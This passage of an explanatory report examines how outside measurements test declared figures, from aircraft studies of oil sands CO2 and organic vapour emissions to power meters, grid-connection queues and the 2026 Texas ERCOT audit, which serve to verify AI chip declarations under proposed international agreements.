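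The operators may still have followed the rules, as oil and gas companies could under the earlier methane rule. According to EPA's information sheet, ammonia plants should report the methane from their combustion units, meaning gas that passes through a burner without igniting. The standard factor is about 1 gram of methane per GJ of gas burned, which would give about 430 tonnes if the industry had burned all the gas it used. Much of that gas was feedstock that never reached a burner, so the reported 200 tonnes is about what the combustion formula would produce, with nothing added for leaking valves and seals.

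### Aircraft over the oil sands

In northern Alberta, companies dig up sand soaked in bitumen, a tar-like oil, and turn much of the bitumen into synthetic crude. They burn some of the gas and coke that this process yields, so they buy only part of the fuel they use.

For *Measured Canadian oil sands CO2 emissions are higher than estimates* (2019), Liggio, Li and colleagues, most of whom worked for Canada's federal environment ministry, used an aircraft to measure carbon dioxide emissions in August and September 2013. The aircraft flew around each site at between 5 and 12 heights, tracing the walls of an imaginary box. The researchers then calculated a mass balance using air instead of fuel, multiplying the extra carbon dioxide in the air by the wind speed through each wall to get the tonnes leaving the box every hour.

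| Site | Measured, tonnes an hour | Annual estimate compared with report | Chance of so large a gap from variation between flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syncrude Mildred Lake | 1,650 | +123% (including the Aurora mine) | 0.04% |
| Suncor | 1,220 | +13% | Under 20% |
| Canadian Natural Horizon | 538 | +36% | Under 10% |
| Shell Albian and Jackpine | 423 | +38% | Under 10% |

With methane included, the estimate for surface mining was 17 million tonnes a year, or 64 percent, above what the companies had reported. Syncrude accounted for about 13 million tonnes of that gap, and only its gap was statistically significant. But the test accounts only for differences between flights, so an error shared by all of them, such as a mistake in scaling hours of measurements up to a year, would not change the 0.04 percent figure.

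The main dispute was over how to scale the measurements up to a full year. The aircraft measured for a few hours on a few days, so Liggio and colleagues used stack monitors for nitrogen oxides to judge whether the plant was running harder or more gently than usual. They then multiplied emissions per barrel by the year's production. Fu, who worked for Alberta's environment ministry, and Legge objected in *Uncertainty and bias in Liggio et al. (2019) on CO2 emissions* (2023) that the monitors at Syncrude covered only two heaters out of 22 stationary sources, and that these emitted only 2.2 percent of the site's nitrogen oxides. They calculated that without the nitrogen oxide adjustment, the estimate for Syncrude would be 17.0 million tonnes instead of 24.5 million. They also noted that, at C$65 a tonne, the missing 17 million tonnes would be worth C$1.1 billion a year.

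Liggio and Li (2023), in *Reply to: Uncertainty and bias in Liggio et al. (2019)*, agreed that the monitor data were probably incomplete but denied using them directly to scale carbon dioxide. That is hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper, whose equations use those monitors' readings to convert hourly emissions to monthly ones. The objection therefore still applies, though how much it changes the estimate is uncertain. The average correction that Liggio and colleagues published for Syncrude would raise the estimate by about 20 percent, whereas Fu and Legge calculated 44 percent.

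Even without the correction, the estimate is higher than the reported figure. Syncrude had reported about 11 million tonnes for Mildred Lake and Aurora together, but multiplying Mildred Lake's hourly average by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 14.5 million tonnes for that site alone.

The critics also found an arithmetic error in a cross-check based on sulphur dioxide. Liggio, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Author Correction*, cut the affected stack estimates by about 30 percent. For Syncrude's stacks, the corrected cross-check gives 9.8 million tonnes, compared with 15.9 million from the flights and 8.2 million reported. Liggio and Li answered that satellites had measured about 30 percent more sulphur dioxide than the companies reported that year. That would raise the cross-check to 12.7 million tonnes, roughly midway between the flight estimate and the reported figure.

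Changes in fuel over the year could also affect the annual estimate. Per unit of energy, petroleum coke emits about 74 percent more carbon dioxide than natural gas, by the IPCC's default factors. Liggio and colleagues played this down because coke contains only 10 to 15 percent more carbon than the gas it replaces, but that compares equal weights, and a boiler needs a given amount of heat. Still, Syncrude's use of coke varied by less than 10 percent from month to month. If coke supplied 30 percent of the heat during the flights and 27 percent in a normal month, the annual estimate would be only about 2 percent too high.

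A full carbon balance would be a better test than more argument about scaling. Syncrude's 13-million-tonne gap contains 3.5 million tonnes of carbon, roughly 30 percent of the carbon in the synthetic crude it produced that year. An oil company with good records of the bitumen and gas going in and the crude and coke coming out would find a loss of that size hard to overlook. Either those records are missing a lot of carbon or the aircraft figure is too high.

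The same federal ministry also found a gap in a later study led by Sumi Wren, *Aircraft and satellite observations reveal historical gap between top-down and bottom-up CO2* (2023). The study estimated carbon dioxide emissions from satellite and company data on nitrogen oxides and the ratio of carbon dioxide to nitrogen oxides that aircraft had measured in the plumes. Its estimates for surface mining averaged more than 65 percent above the reported figures from 2005 to 2020. For the whole region, including sites that pump bitumen from deep wells, the gap was at least 31 million tonnes a year from 2018 to 2020, with an uncertainty of 8 million.

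Mark Cameron of the Pathways Alliance, which represents the largest oil sands companies, called the single ratio simplistic, according to paNOW's *Oilsands emissions could be underestimated by current measuring methods, study says* (2023). He also said that there were too few flights and that the researchers had ignored days when sites shut down. The objection about shutdowns is weaker against this study than against the 2013 one, because nitrogen oxides seen by satellite should fall when a site shuts down. The ratio is a more serious concern, because cleaner burners would cut a company's nitrogen oxides but not its carbon dioxide. The ratios measured on flights in 2013 and 2018 matched, but an error common to both campaigns would affect every year of the reconstruction.

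### Organic vapours from the same sites

Oil also releases organic gases as it evaporates. For *Total organic carbon measurements reveal major gaps in petrochemical emissions reporting* (2024), He, Ditto and colleagues flew over the oil sands 30 times between April and July 2018 with two carbon dioxide analysers. A catalyst in front of one analyser converted organic gases to carbon dioxide, so the difference between the readings showed how much organic carbon was in the air. Earlier surveys had looked for particular compounds and missed the rest. The 2024 totals exclude methane.

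Organic carbon emissions at the three highest-emitting sites were an estimated 20 to 64 times what the companies had reported. The 12 sites studied released about 1.59 million tonnes of organic carbon a year, slightly more than the reported total for all human sources in Canada combined. Most of it came from heavier vapours that standard methods rarely measure. In the laboratory, waste from the mines gave off these vapours for weeks after it had dried, so it may be one source the companies had not counted.

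The loss averaged about 1 percent of the petroleum extracted, so, like a gas leak, it could be too small to detect within the measurement error of a carbon balance. It also can't explain the carbon dioxide gap, because the aircraft measured the vapour and the carbon dioxide separately. Even if all the vapour eventually turned into carbon dioxide, it would make 5.8 million tonnes a year, and the gap is 31 million.

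He and colleagues scaled by nitrogen oxides again to get annual figures, this time using the reported annual totals. Multiplying the hourly rates by the hours in a year gave results that differed by a factor of 2.2 on average and 3 at most. Even dividing the estimates by 3 would leave them at about 7 to 21 times the reported amounts.

The industry did not contest these results as directly. Cameron said that companies follow the federal ministry's standards and would work with it on better measurement, according to JPT's *Canada's Oil Sands Spew Massive Amounts of Unmonitored Polluting Gases*. In the same article, Janetta McKenzie of the Pembina Institute, a think tank, said that nobody had broken any rules and that the rules themselves had problems. But Canada's pollutant inventory already requires oil sands operators to report the heavier vapours, according to He and colleagues. They write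 that few operators did so in 2018, and that by 2021 the reported amount was still only about 1 percent of the total the researchers had measured.

### Which reports an outside measurement can test

The detection formula from the coal plant comparison also applies here. In the next table, each error is treated as one standard deviation, and the false-alarm rate is set at 5 percent. The satellite figure comes from the test of Climate Trace's estimates for 65 American power plants.

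| Measurement | Error | Understatement detected four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, sulphur dioxide from one stack in one hour | 4% | 10% |
| Aircraft, a year's carbon dioxide from an oil sands site, one flight | 17–32% | 42–80% |
| Satellite images, a year's carbon dioxide from a power station | 46% | None |

The first result comes from an oil sands stack with its own monitor, where Liggio and colleagues compared the aircraft and monitor readings for the same hour. Carbon dioxide is harder to measure from an aircraft because ordinary air contains so much of it. Uncertainty about that background alone changed their results by 1 to 33 percent, depending on the flight.

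Comparing measured and reported emissions for the same hour is still the fairest test, since neither figure has to be scaled up to a year. American power stations publish hourly stack readings, so an aircraft crew can check its measurements against a monitor's readings for the same hour. One flight would probably not reveal that a monitor reads 5 percent low, but repeated flights could if the aircraft's errors varied from day to day. If an oil sands mine or an ammonia plant publishes only an annual total, the crew has no reported figure to compare with a single afternoon's measurements.

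For methane, even rough measurements can test a single report because the errors in the reports are so large. The estimates for the six ammonia plants were uncertain by 55 to 67 percent, far too much to catch a report that was 20 percent low, but even the smallest discrepancy, at Beatrice, was a factor of about 18. There was little doubt that the plants were leaking, because the car had found clean air upwind of them and most of the uncertainty was about the size of the plume.

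A penalty based on the missing tonnes would need more visits. If a valve sticks open for one week a year, a crew that comes on a random day has a 1 in 52 chance of seeing the leak. A crew that sees it and assumes it lasted all year will estimate 52 times the actual loss.

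## Converting electricity use into computing capacity

An electricity meter runs all year, so an inspector does not have to extrapolate from a few hours of measurements, as the aircraft crews did. Several proposed international agreements on AI would limit or supervise the training of the most powerful models, which takes thousands of specialised chips working together for months. The agreements would use power readings to check the computing capacity that companies and governments declare.

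A declaration would list each data centre, the types and numbers of its AI chips, and their combined capacity. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often state capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips with the same computing performance. *Methodology*, which explains how the research group Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres, puts an H100's speed at 1.979 quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. A site with 10,000 H100s and 10,000 chips that are twice as fast has 30,000 H100-equivalents.

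*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven include a registry of chip locations and five include power monitoring. Under most such schemes, existing chips would enter the system through declarations, and power monitoring would help find undeclared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also proposes putting power meters inside declared data centres, to check that the computing an operator reports adds up to the total implied by the readings. A sealed meter on the power cable would be outside the operator's control, unlike the chips and their built-in counters.

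Inspectors could also count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes self-reports, followed by visits to count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Chips are separate items, like the sealed fuel assemblies in a nuclear plant, so a careful count should match the declaration exactly. But inspectors have to enter the building to count them, and a power reading could help them decide which buildings to visit.

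### From chips to megawatts

The conversion multiplies four quantities:

facility power = chips × power per chip × load × PUE

The power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the rest of the server. NVIDIA rates the H100 at a maximum of 700 watts. A DGX H100 server contains eight of them and, according to NVIDIA, draws up to about 10.2 kW, or 1,275 watts per chip. The extra 575 watts per chip go to ordinary processors, memory, networking and other parts of the server.

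Newer chips need more power than the H100. The maximum is 1.79 kW per chip in NVIDIA's B200 server and 1.81 kW in the B300 server, which NVIDIA sells as its successor. The Vera Rubin system, which NVIDIA describes as in full production, has 72 chips per rack. NVIDIA's planning figure for the rack is 227 kW, or 3.15 kW per chip. An inspector who knows only that a building's servers draw 10 MW at full power therefore can't tell whether they contain 7,800 H100s or 3,200 Rubin chips.

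Network switches and management computers outside the servers also use power, so Epoch AI adds 14 percent for them. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a server maker's design for whole data centres, allows 5 MW for every 1,152 Rubin chips. The 16 racks that hold those chips use 3.6 MW, leaving 1.4 MW for everything else.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, every 100 MW of computing needs another 20 MW for cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. Google's data centres averaged 1.09 in 2025, while the Uptime Institute, an industry body, found an average of 1.44 at data centres of 30 MW or more. Epoch AI's *Estimation* cites a US report that put specialised AI sites at 1.14 in 2023, against 1.43 for all American data centres. Cooling takes more power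 on a hot afternoon than it does on average over the year, so for peak demand Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 elsewhere.

Load is the share of its maximum power that the equipment draws. AI data centres typically average 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch AI. Even busy chips may draw less than their maximum, and NVIDIA warns that its planning figures do not predict what a given workload will draw. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) compared estimates with the measured power of eight-chip H100 servers during training. Estimates based on maximum power were off by 27 to 37 percent. If these were overestimates, as one would expect, the servers were drawing about 73 to 79 percent of the maximum.

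### Testing a declaration of 60,000 chips

Suppose an operator declares 60,000 H100s at a site with a PUE of 1.2, and the meter at the site's entrance reads 120 MW. The inspector can run the formula in both directions:

- Most that the declared chips can draw: 60,000 × 1.275 kW × 1.2 = 92 MW
- Chips needed to draw 120 MW at full power: 120,000 kW ÷ (1.275 kW × 1.2) = 78,000
- Chips needed at 75 percent of full power: 78,000 ÷ 0.75 = 105,000

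The reading may not prove that the site has at least 18,000 undeclared chips, because the calculation leaves out the switches and management computers and depends on the PUE.

| Assumption | Most that 60,000 H100s can draw | Chips implied by 120 MW at full power | Chips implied at 75% of full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE of 1.2, servers only | 92 MW | 78,000 | 105,000 |
| PUE of 1.2, with 14% for other computing equipment | 105 MW | 69,000 | 92,000 |
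| PUE of 1.4, with 14% for other computing equipment | 122 MW | 59,000 | 79,000 |

In the last row, an honest operator with inefficient cooling could draw 120 MW with the chips it declared. The inspector therefore needs evidence of the PUE before accusing the operator. A second meter on the supply to the computing equipment would avoid the problem, because the cooling system's electricity would not pass through it. The declared chips and their network could draw at most 87 MW through that meter.

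Once the inspector has determined the site's overheads, a reading above the maximum for the declared chips contradicts the declaration, since 60,000 chips cannot draw the power of 78,000. A low reading is much weaker evidence. If the meter at the entrance showed 50 MW, the site might have 60,000 chips running at 54 percent of full power, or 33,000 running at full power and the rest not installed. A government that wanted to exaggerate its capacity could declare chips it did not own and explain the low reading as idle time.

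Extra chips can also go undetected if chips are idle some of the time. A load of 92 MW could come from 60,000 H100s at full power, 75,000 at 80 percent or 100,000 at 60 percent. An operator could therefore have 15,000 to 40,000 undeclared chips without exceeding the limit. The year's highest reading is a better test than the average because more of the chips are likely to be busy then.

Adjustable power limits weaken even that test. According to the trade site Hashrate Index, a Vera Rubin rack draws about 230 kW at its highest setting and 190 kW at a more efficient one. NVIDIA also sells software that moves unused power from one group of chips to another. NVIDIA says this software, together with a cooling system that can use water at 45°C, lets an operator fit up to 40 percent more chips within a site's power limit. A site with enough power for 20,000 Rubin chips might then hold 28,000. Operators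 have a commercial reason to do this where grid connections are scarce, so an inspector can't treat it as a sign of cheating.

An inspector who knew what the chips were doing could predict their power more closely. The 2025 study of H100 servers fitted a statistical model to measurements, which cut the average error to 11.5 percent. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14 percent. Under the test applied earlier to coal plants, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the inspector would detect a 36 percent excess four times in five. For a declaration of 60,000 chips, that excess is more than 21,000 chips. Adding up thousands of servers may not reduce the error, because servers running the same program are likely to share it.

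### Why a kilowatt-hour does not fix the amount of computation

Each carbon atom that burns completely yields one molecule of carbon dioxide, whatever the furnace. Electricity has a similar balance with heat, because nearly all the energy that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. An inspector could therefore check a power meter against the cooling system. Epoch AI uses this link to estimate power from satellite images, by counting and measuring the fans on the cooling units. It expects 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. An inspector cannot tell from the heat or the electricity how many operations the chips performed, because the energy per operation depends on the chip, the number format and the software.

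The table divides the maximum speed of three systems by their maximum power. The figures come from NVIDIA, except the speed of the Vera Rubin rack, which comes from Hashrate Index. The speeds exclude the doubling that NVIDIA advertises for calculations in which half the values are zero.

| System | Number format | Operations per kilowatt-hour, in billion billions |
|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 16-bit | 2.8 |
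| H100 server | 8-bit | 5.6 |
| B200 server | 8-bit | 9.1 |
| B200 server | 4-bit | 18 |
| Vera Rubin rack, training | 4-bit | 40 |

The same amount of electricity powers 14 times as many operations in the last row as in the first. The operations are not equivalent, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a 16-bit number can take more than 65,000. Developers use the shorter formats where a model works well enough with less precision. An agreement that limited training by the number of operations would have to state which formats counted and how.

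Even when both use 8-bit numbers, a B200 server performs about 60 percent more operations per kilowatt-hour than an H100 server. A site whose servers can draw 92 MW, cooling included, can run 60,000 H100s or about 43,000 B200s, which are equivalent to about 97,000 H100s. If the operator replaced its H100s with B200s and didn't update its declaration, its computing capacity would rise by about 60 percent while its metered electricity use stayed the same. An undeclared coal delivery would not have a comparable effect. To detect the change, an inspector would have to look at the chips or the operator's purchase records.

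NVIDIA says that training on Vera Rubin takes a quarter as many chips as on the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Each Rubin chip needs about 1.8 times as much power, so electricity use would fall by a factor of 2.3, close to the factor of 2.2 between the last two rows of the table. NVIDIA claims a much larger gain for running a finished model. Its chart shows Rubin servers producing up to ten times as many tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) per megawatt as B200 servers. The higher rated speed explains a factor of about three at most. The rest probably comes from faster memory, better connections between chips and software that keeps the chips busier.

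Real data centres differ in the same way. The largest site by power in Epoch AI's data for late 2026 was Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, with 1,037 MW of computing equipment and 818,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had less power, at 946 MW, but 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 49 percent more capacity per megawatt. Amazon designs its own chips, while SpaceXAI mainly uses NVIDIA's.

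Capacity per megawatt can change just as much at a single site over time. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the Nebraska data centre at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW in September 2026, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Capacity would grow 4.5-fold and power 1.7-fold. These comparisons show how much the choice of chip matters, but they can't confirm the conversion formula, because Epoch AI often calculates a site's capacity from its power and an assumed type of chip.

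### How far energy use limits the computation

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much the energy per operation can vary on one chip. They multiplied large tables of numbers on an NVIDIA A100, the predecessor of the H100, using 60 combinations of number format, data and place in memory. The number format alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. The data changed it by a factor of 1.88, because some values make more of the chip's transistors switch than others. The place in memory changed it by only 4 percent.

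Petroleum coke emits only about 1.74 times as much carbon dioxide per unit of energy as natural gas, so an inspector who doesn't know the number format faces far more uncertainty than one who doesn't know the fuel. An inspector who knows the format but not the data faces about as much uncertainty as one who doesn't know whether the fuel is coke or gas.

Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how much undeclared computation a perfect power meter could miss. They assumed that the inspector knew the declared number format and that the declared work had really run. In one experiment, the chip performed undeclared operations equal to 41 percent of its capacity while using the same total energy as in an honest run. The theoretical upper limit was 116 percent, which is above 100 percent because the researchers measured capacity in the declared format and undeclared work could use a faster one.

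The upper limit overstates how much useful work is possible, because it is based on the energy used to multiply zeros, which achieves nothing. When the researchers ran part of a real language model on the chip, each operation used at least five times as much energy. Using that figure in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the limit to about 40 percent.

Kimpson and colleagues reduced the limit to 6 percent with further assumptions, chiefly that the inspector can repeat the declared work on similar chips and knows the speed at which the operator's chips were running. Nobody yet has a deployable way to observe that speed from outside. The measurements also come from only one type of chip, using the chip's own power sensor. The researchers have no equivalent limit for a whole data centre, where an operator can spread its work over thousands of chips in many ways.

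Baker and colleagues list a related problem as unsolved. To compare declared work with a meter reading, the inspector has to predict how fast a program should run on a given set of chips and how much power it should draw. If the operator's program is inefficient, the chips will use more energy than predicted, and the inspector may mistake the extra energy use for hidden work.

### Recognising training from a fast meter

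A meter that takes several readings a second can help show whether chips are training a model or answering users' requests (inference). When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. This cycle repeats about once a second. Chips doing inference usually have no common rhythm, because requests start and finish at different times.

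In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the same three researchers, Kimpson, Baker and Graham, tested whether an inspector could pick out this rhythm across a whole data centre. They simulated sites that had declared inference as their main work. In some simulations the declaration was true, and in others a large training run replaced the inference. A few small training jobs ran in the background in both cases, so the method had to distinguish the large run from weaker rhythms.

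In a real training run, all the chips wait for the slowest one, so the cycle lengthens when a chip overheats or a network link becomes congested. The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a signal as its frequency drifts. The software splits a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It then looks for the strongest series of frequencies, one from each piece, without large jumps between pieces.

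With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the method detected every training run whose rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96 percent of those whose rhythm drifted most. A simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of the steady runs but only 23 percent of those with moderate drift.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. A meter that stores one total every 15 minutes would not show the rhythm at all, so an inspector would probably need to install a faster one.

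A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate per period means about three false alarms a day at an honest site. To reduce these, Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from successive periods under a stricter rule. There was then a false alarm on only 3 of 2,000 simulated days at an honest site.

All these data were synthetic. The simulated training was based on published measurements, but the researchers devised the model of inference themselves and did not check it against recordings from real data centres. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, honest operators will trigger more alarms. Some inference may well be regular, such as when chips process a large batch of test questions in step.

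Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment on real hardware in which a probe around a chip's power cables distinguished training from inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy. That probe took millions of readings a second from one chip. A meter at the entrance to a building records the combined power of thousands of chips, and batteries or power supplies may have already smoothed out the rhythm of training. Measuring a single chip can't settle whether the building's meter could detect training, because a chip that trains alone doesn't have to wait for other chips. On one A100, the training cycle changed the power by only about 0.4 percent.

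Any load with a similar cycle can look like training. The researchers simulated five loads that were not training, including the normal cycling of a power controller and requests that arrived at regular intervals, and three detection rules each flagged all five at least 97 percent of the time. An uncooperative operator can also lower the chance of detection, though this takes extra computation. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that classifying chips' work from power use would probably be difficult against a determined government. They thought it would be easier if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code, because inspectors could then record the power use of each kind of work on that site's meters.

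A detected rhythm does not show how large the training run is. Many proposals would allow training below a set number of operations, so the method would flag permitted runs along with forbidden ones. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to estimate the number of operations from the energy used, with the uncertainty that Kimpson and colleagues found on the A100.

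## Using utility and grid-connection records to check declared data centres

To test a declaration of AI chips, an inspector first has to find out how much power the site uses. Several organisations already keep relevant records. Utilities meter electricity for billing, grid operators collect connection requests to plan power lines, and environmental agencies license generators because they pollute. None of these organisations counts chips, so an inspector can use their records only to compare the site's power with what the declared chips would need.

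| Record | Keeper | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | Utility or network company | Electricity the site took from the grid | Misses on-site generation |
| Connection request | Grid operator | Power a developer says it may want | Often far above eventual use |
| Connection agreement | Utility and customer | The most power the site may take | The site may use much less for years |
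| Air permit | Environmental regulator | Number and size of generators | Says little about how often they run |
| Gas bill | Gas supplier | Fuel delivered to the site | Electricity produced depends on the generators' efficiency |
| Mandatory data-centre report | Energy ministry or EU database | Whatever the operator reports | Some operators do not report |

### Billing meters

A billing meter is the closest equivalent of a coal invoice, because the buyer and seller again have opposite reasons to check it. Meters for large customers are normally accurate to well within 1 percent, and a data centre's operator can't change the utility's copy of the readings.

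Matching meters to data centres is harder, because the account may be in a property company's name and a large campus may have several meters. With the server power and cooling assumed in the earlier examples, each H100 needs about 1.53 kW at full power. If an inspector finds only four of a campus's five meters and sees 80 MW instead of 100 MW, they will conclude that the site can run 52,000 H100s when it can run 65,000.

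Ireland has shown that a government can do this matching for a whole country. Its Central Statistics Office identifies data centres in the network company's meter readings and publishes their combined use. Their share of the country's metered electricity rose from 5 percent in 2015 to 22 percent in 2024, when they used nearly 7,000 GWh. Companies' own reports could not have provided that total, because many give only a worldwide figure and some publish nothing, whereas the utility bills every customer.

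The Irish figure is equivalent to a constant load of about 800 MW, enough for 520,000 H100s. Ireland has far fewer than that, because most of its data centres run ordinary servers for websites, storage and business software. Meter readings can disprove a declaration if the declared computers would have needed more power than the site received, but they can't show what kind of computer used the power.

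### Why connection requests overstate demand

Developers must request a grid connection long before they install chips, so these requests could give inspectors early notice of large new sites. But the requests are a poor guide to how much power those sites will use.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of Texas. Large customers had asked it for 63 GW of connections at the end of 2024 and 226 GW by November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. ERCOT (2026) told a Texas Senate hearing that the total had reached about 474 GW by June 2026, roughly 90 percent of it for data centres. Peak demand on the grid is only about 86 GW.

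The April 2026 figures from ERCOT show how far most of these projects were from operating:

| Stage | GW | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted yet | 321.0 | 72% |
| Under review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Met the grid's connection requirements | 22.0 | 5% |
| Approved to switch on but not operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |

Even the last row overstates how much power the sites draw at one time, because ERCOT adds up the highest load it has ever recorded at each site, and the sites may have reached those peaks on different days. An inspector checking one site's declaration would still want that site's peak.

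Duplicate requests account for part of the excess. A company that wants one 300 MW site may apply in five places and build wherever it can connect soonest, which adds 1,500 MW to the queue for 300 MW of real demand. In a digest of the Latitude Media article, Energy Central reports that many of the Texas requests appear to be "phantom" loads from large cloud companies shopping for sites in this way. Other requests are speculative. A developer may apply before it has a tenant, hoping that a place in the queue will attract one.

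The total can also jump when a single utility submits its customers' requests. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) attributes the rise past 410 GW to a batch of requests from Oncor. An inspector who treated the increase as new computing capacity would be badly mistaken.

### From requested to actual power

ERCOT has compared some earlier requests with what customers later used. *2025 RTP Load Update* (Haesler, 2025) describes projects that have no signed contract but are backed by an "officer letter", in which a utility executive vouches for the project. Of the load that these projects were due to bring into service in 2024, 55.4 percent was in service by February 2025. Separately, data centres due to open between 2022 and 2024 used 49.8 percent of the load they had requested.

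ERCOT multiplied the two percentages, so a 100 MW data centre with an officer letter counted as 27.6 MW in its 2025 transmission plan. That figure may be too low if the 49.8 percent already reflects some data centres that opened late, because ERCOT would then have deducted the delay twice. But most of the requests in the 2026 queue had not even reached the officer-letter stage, so a smaller share of them may turn into real demand.

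The 2025 plan counted projects with signed contracts in full, but a site with a contract may not use all its power either. Operators install chips in phases, keep some capacity in reserve and rarely run everything at once. Dates can also slip. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that, according to the utility AEP, the timing of 41 GW of contracted load depends on available resources.

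An inspector who estimates the number of chips in use from contracted power alone can be off by a factor of two or more. For example, a 100 MW connection could supply 65,000 H100s, but a site drawing 49.8 percent of that power is running the equivalent of about 33,000 at full power.

A connection agreement is more useful as an upper limit on the power a site can draw from the grid. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 H100s at a site with a limit of 100 MW. Running all the chips at full power would take 153 MW, so either some of them are missing or idle, or the site has another source of electricity.

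Grid planners face the same problem in their forecasts. A 2023 Texas law requires ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, to include in its forecast any requests that utilities have attested to in writing, according to S&P Global. In 2025, regulators let ERCOT use a lower forecast, which put peak demand in 2031 at 150 to 156 GW. The preliminary 2026 forecast, before any such adjustment, was 368 GW for 2032. Texas Public Radio's *ERCOT says state's energy demand is growing* (2026) reports that grid officials thought this was probably too high.

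ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) suggested two remedies. The grid operator could scale the requests down by the share of earlier computing projects that had connected on time, or count only projects that qualified for a new joint study called Batch Zero. ERCOT preferred the second, mainly because it would produce a transmission plan that companies could act on, and partly because the industry had examined the study's entry rules more closely.

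### The Texas audit of 2026

Batch Zero covers customers that want 75 MW or more. On 3 August 2026 the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of the data centres in the connection process before any more could join the grid. Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* that the audit covers 250 to 300 projects, with about 200 GW of demand, out of more than 1,800 in the queue.

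The audit is a working example of how an official can test a statement about a site that does not exist yet. For most of the entry rules, developers had only to sign an attestation that they had met them. In the audit, ERCOT can ask for documents that involve someone else:

| Developer's claim | Evidence first required | Further evidence ERCOT can request |
|---|---|---|
| It controls the land | Deed, lease or purchase option | Site design |
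| It has ordered equipment with long delivery times | Attestation | Purchase orders and delivery schedules |
| It has a customer for the power | Attestation | Binding contract with that customer |
| It has hired a main contractor | Attestation | The contract |
| It has provided financial security | Confirmation from the utility | Letter of credit or bank statement |

Some developers also have to disclose any substantially similar requests they have made elsewhere, along with their plans for backup generation and buying electricity. This helps identify duplicate requests, although a developer could still leave one out. Comparing the disclosures with other grids' queues would expose some omissions if the developer applied under a name investigators could recognise. The audit therefore also covers company ownership, and ERCOT can request organisation charts and incorporation papers to check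 it.

ERCOT can inspect certain sites that have asked to connect before April 2027. Finding untouched land would contradict a claim that the site will soon need 300 MW, though cleared land is only weak evidence of how many chips a building will hold.

Developers that fail the check or do not respond lose their place in Batch Zero, so they have a strong reason to answer. On 3 September, ERCOT told utilities which projects had provisionally qualified (*Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers*, 2026). Its question guides for the audit are dated 18 September. The results are due on 10 December 2026, so it is too early to know how many projects will fail.

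In an earlier check, ERCOT reviewed the computer models that developers submit to show how their equipment will behave on the grid. Of the 290 models reviewed by August, only about 18 percent were acceptable at first. This suggests careless or incomplete paperwork more than invented projects, but an international inspector would have to sort through similar problems.

Smaller projects get less scrutiny. In April, 157 data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 25 to 75 MW were waiting to connect in Texas, with a combined demand of about 8.8 GW. ERCOT is asking them for information but not testing whether they qualify, because they are outside Batch Zero. A 25 MW site could run about 16,000 H100s, so a threshold that suits grid planning may be too high for an agreement on AI.

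### What mandatory reports add

A government can also require data centres to report their electricity use. The European Union does this for sites with at least 500 kW of computing equipment, enough for about 390 H100s. Operators report the power demand of their installed computing equipment and their annual electricity use, among other things, but not how many AI chips they have.

The first reports were due in September 2024. The European Commission's first assessment found that only a little over a third of the data centres it believed the rule covered had responded. The database may still cover most of the electricity that data centres use if the missing sites are mostly small, but its totals would be a poor guide to Europe's computing capacity if large operators did not respond.

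A utility could use its meter records to list every customer that draws more than 500 kW, and officials could look for data centres on that list that had not reported. They would still need the operator's report for details the meter does not record, such as how much of the electricity went to computing equipment and how much to cooling.

The United States began with cryptocurrency mines, which are buildings full of specialised computers that run around the clock. Utilities usually record them as ordinary commercial or industrial customers, and no official survey had identified them as a group. In early 2024 EIA, the federal energy statistics agency, searched public sources for them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite its count of 137 mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, the largest at up to 500 MW.

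If the cryptocurrency mines ran at full capacity all year, they would use about 90 TWh, or 2.3 percent of US electricity. The EIA estimated that their actual share in 2023 was between 0.6 and 2.3 percent. The wide range shows that electricity use is hard to estimate from a list of sites without meter readings.

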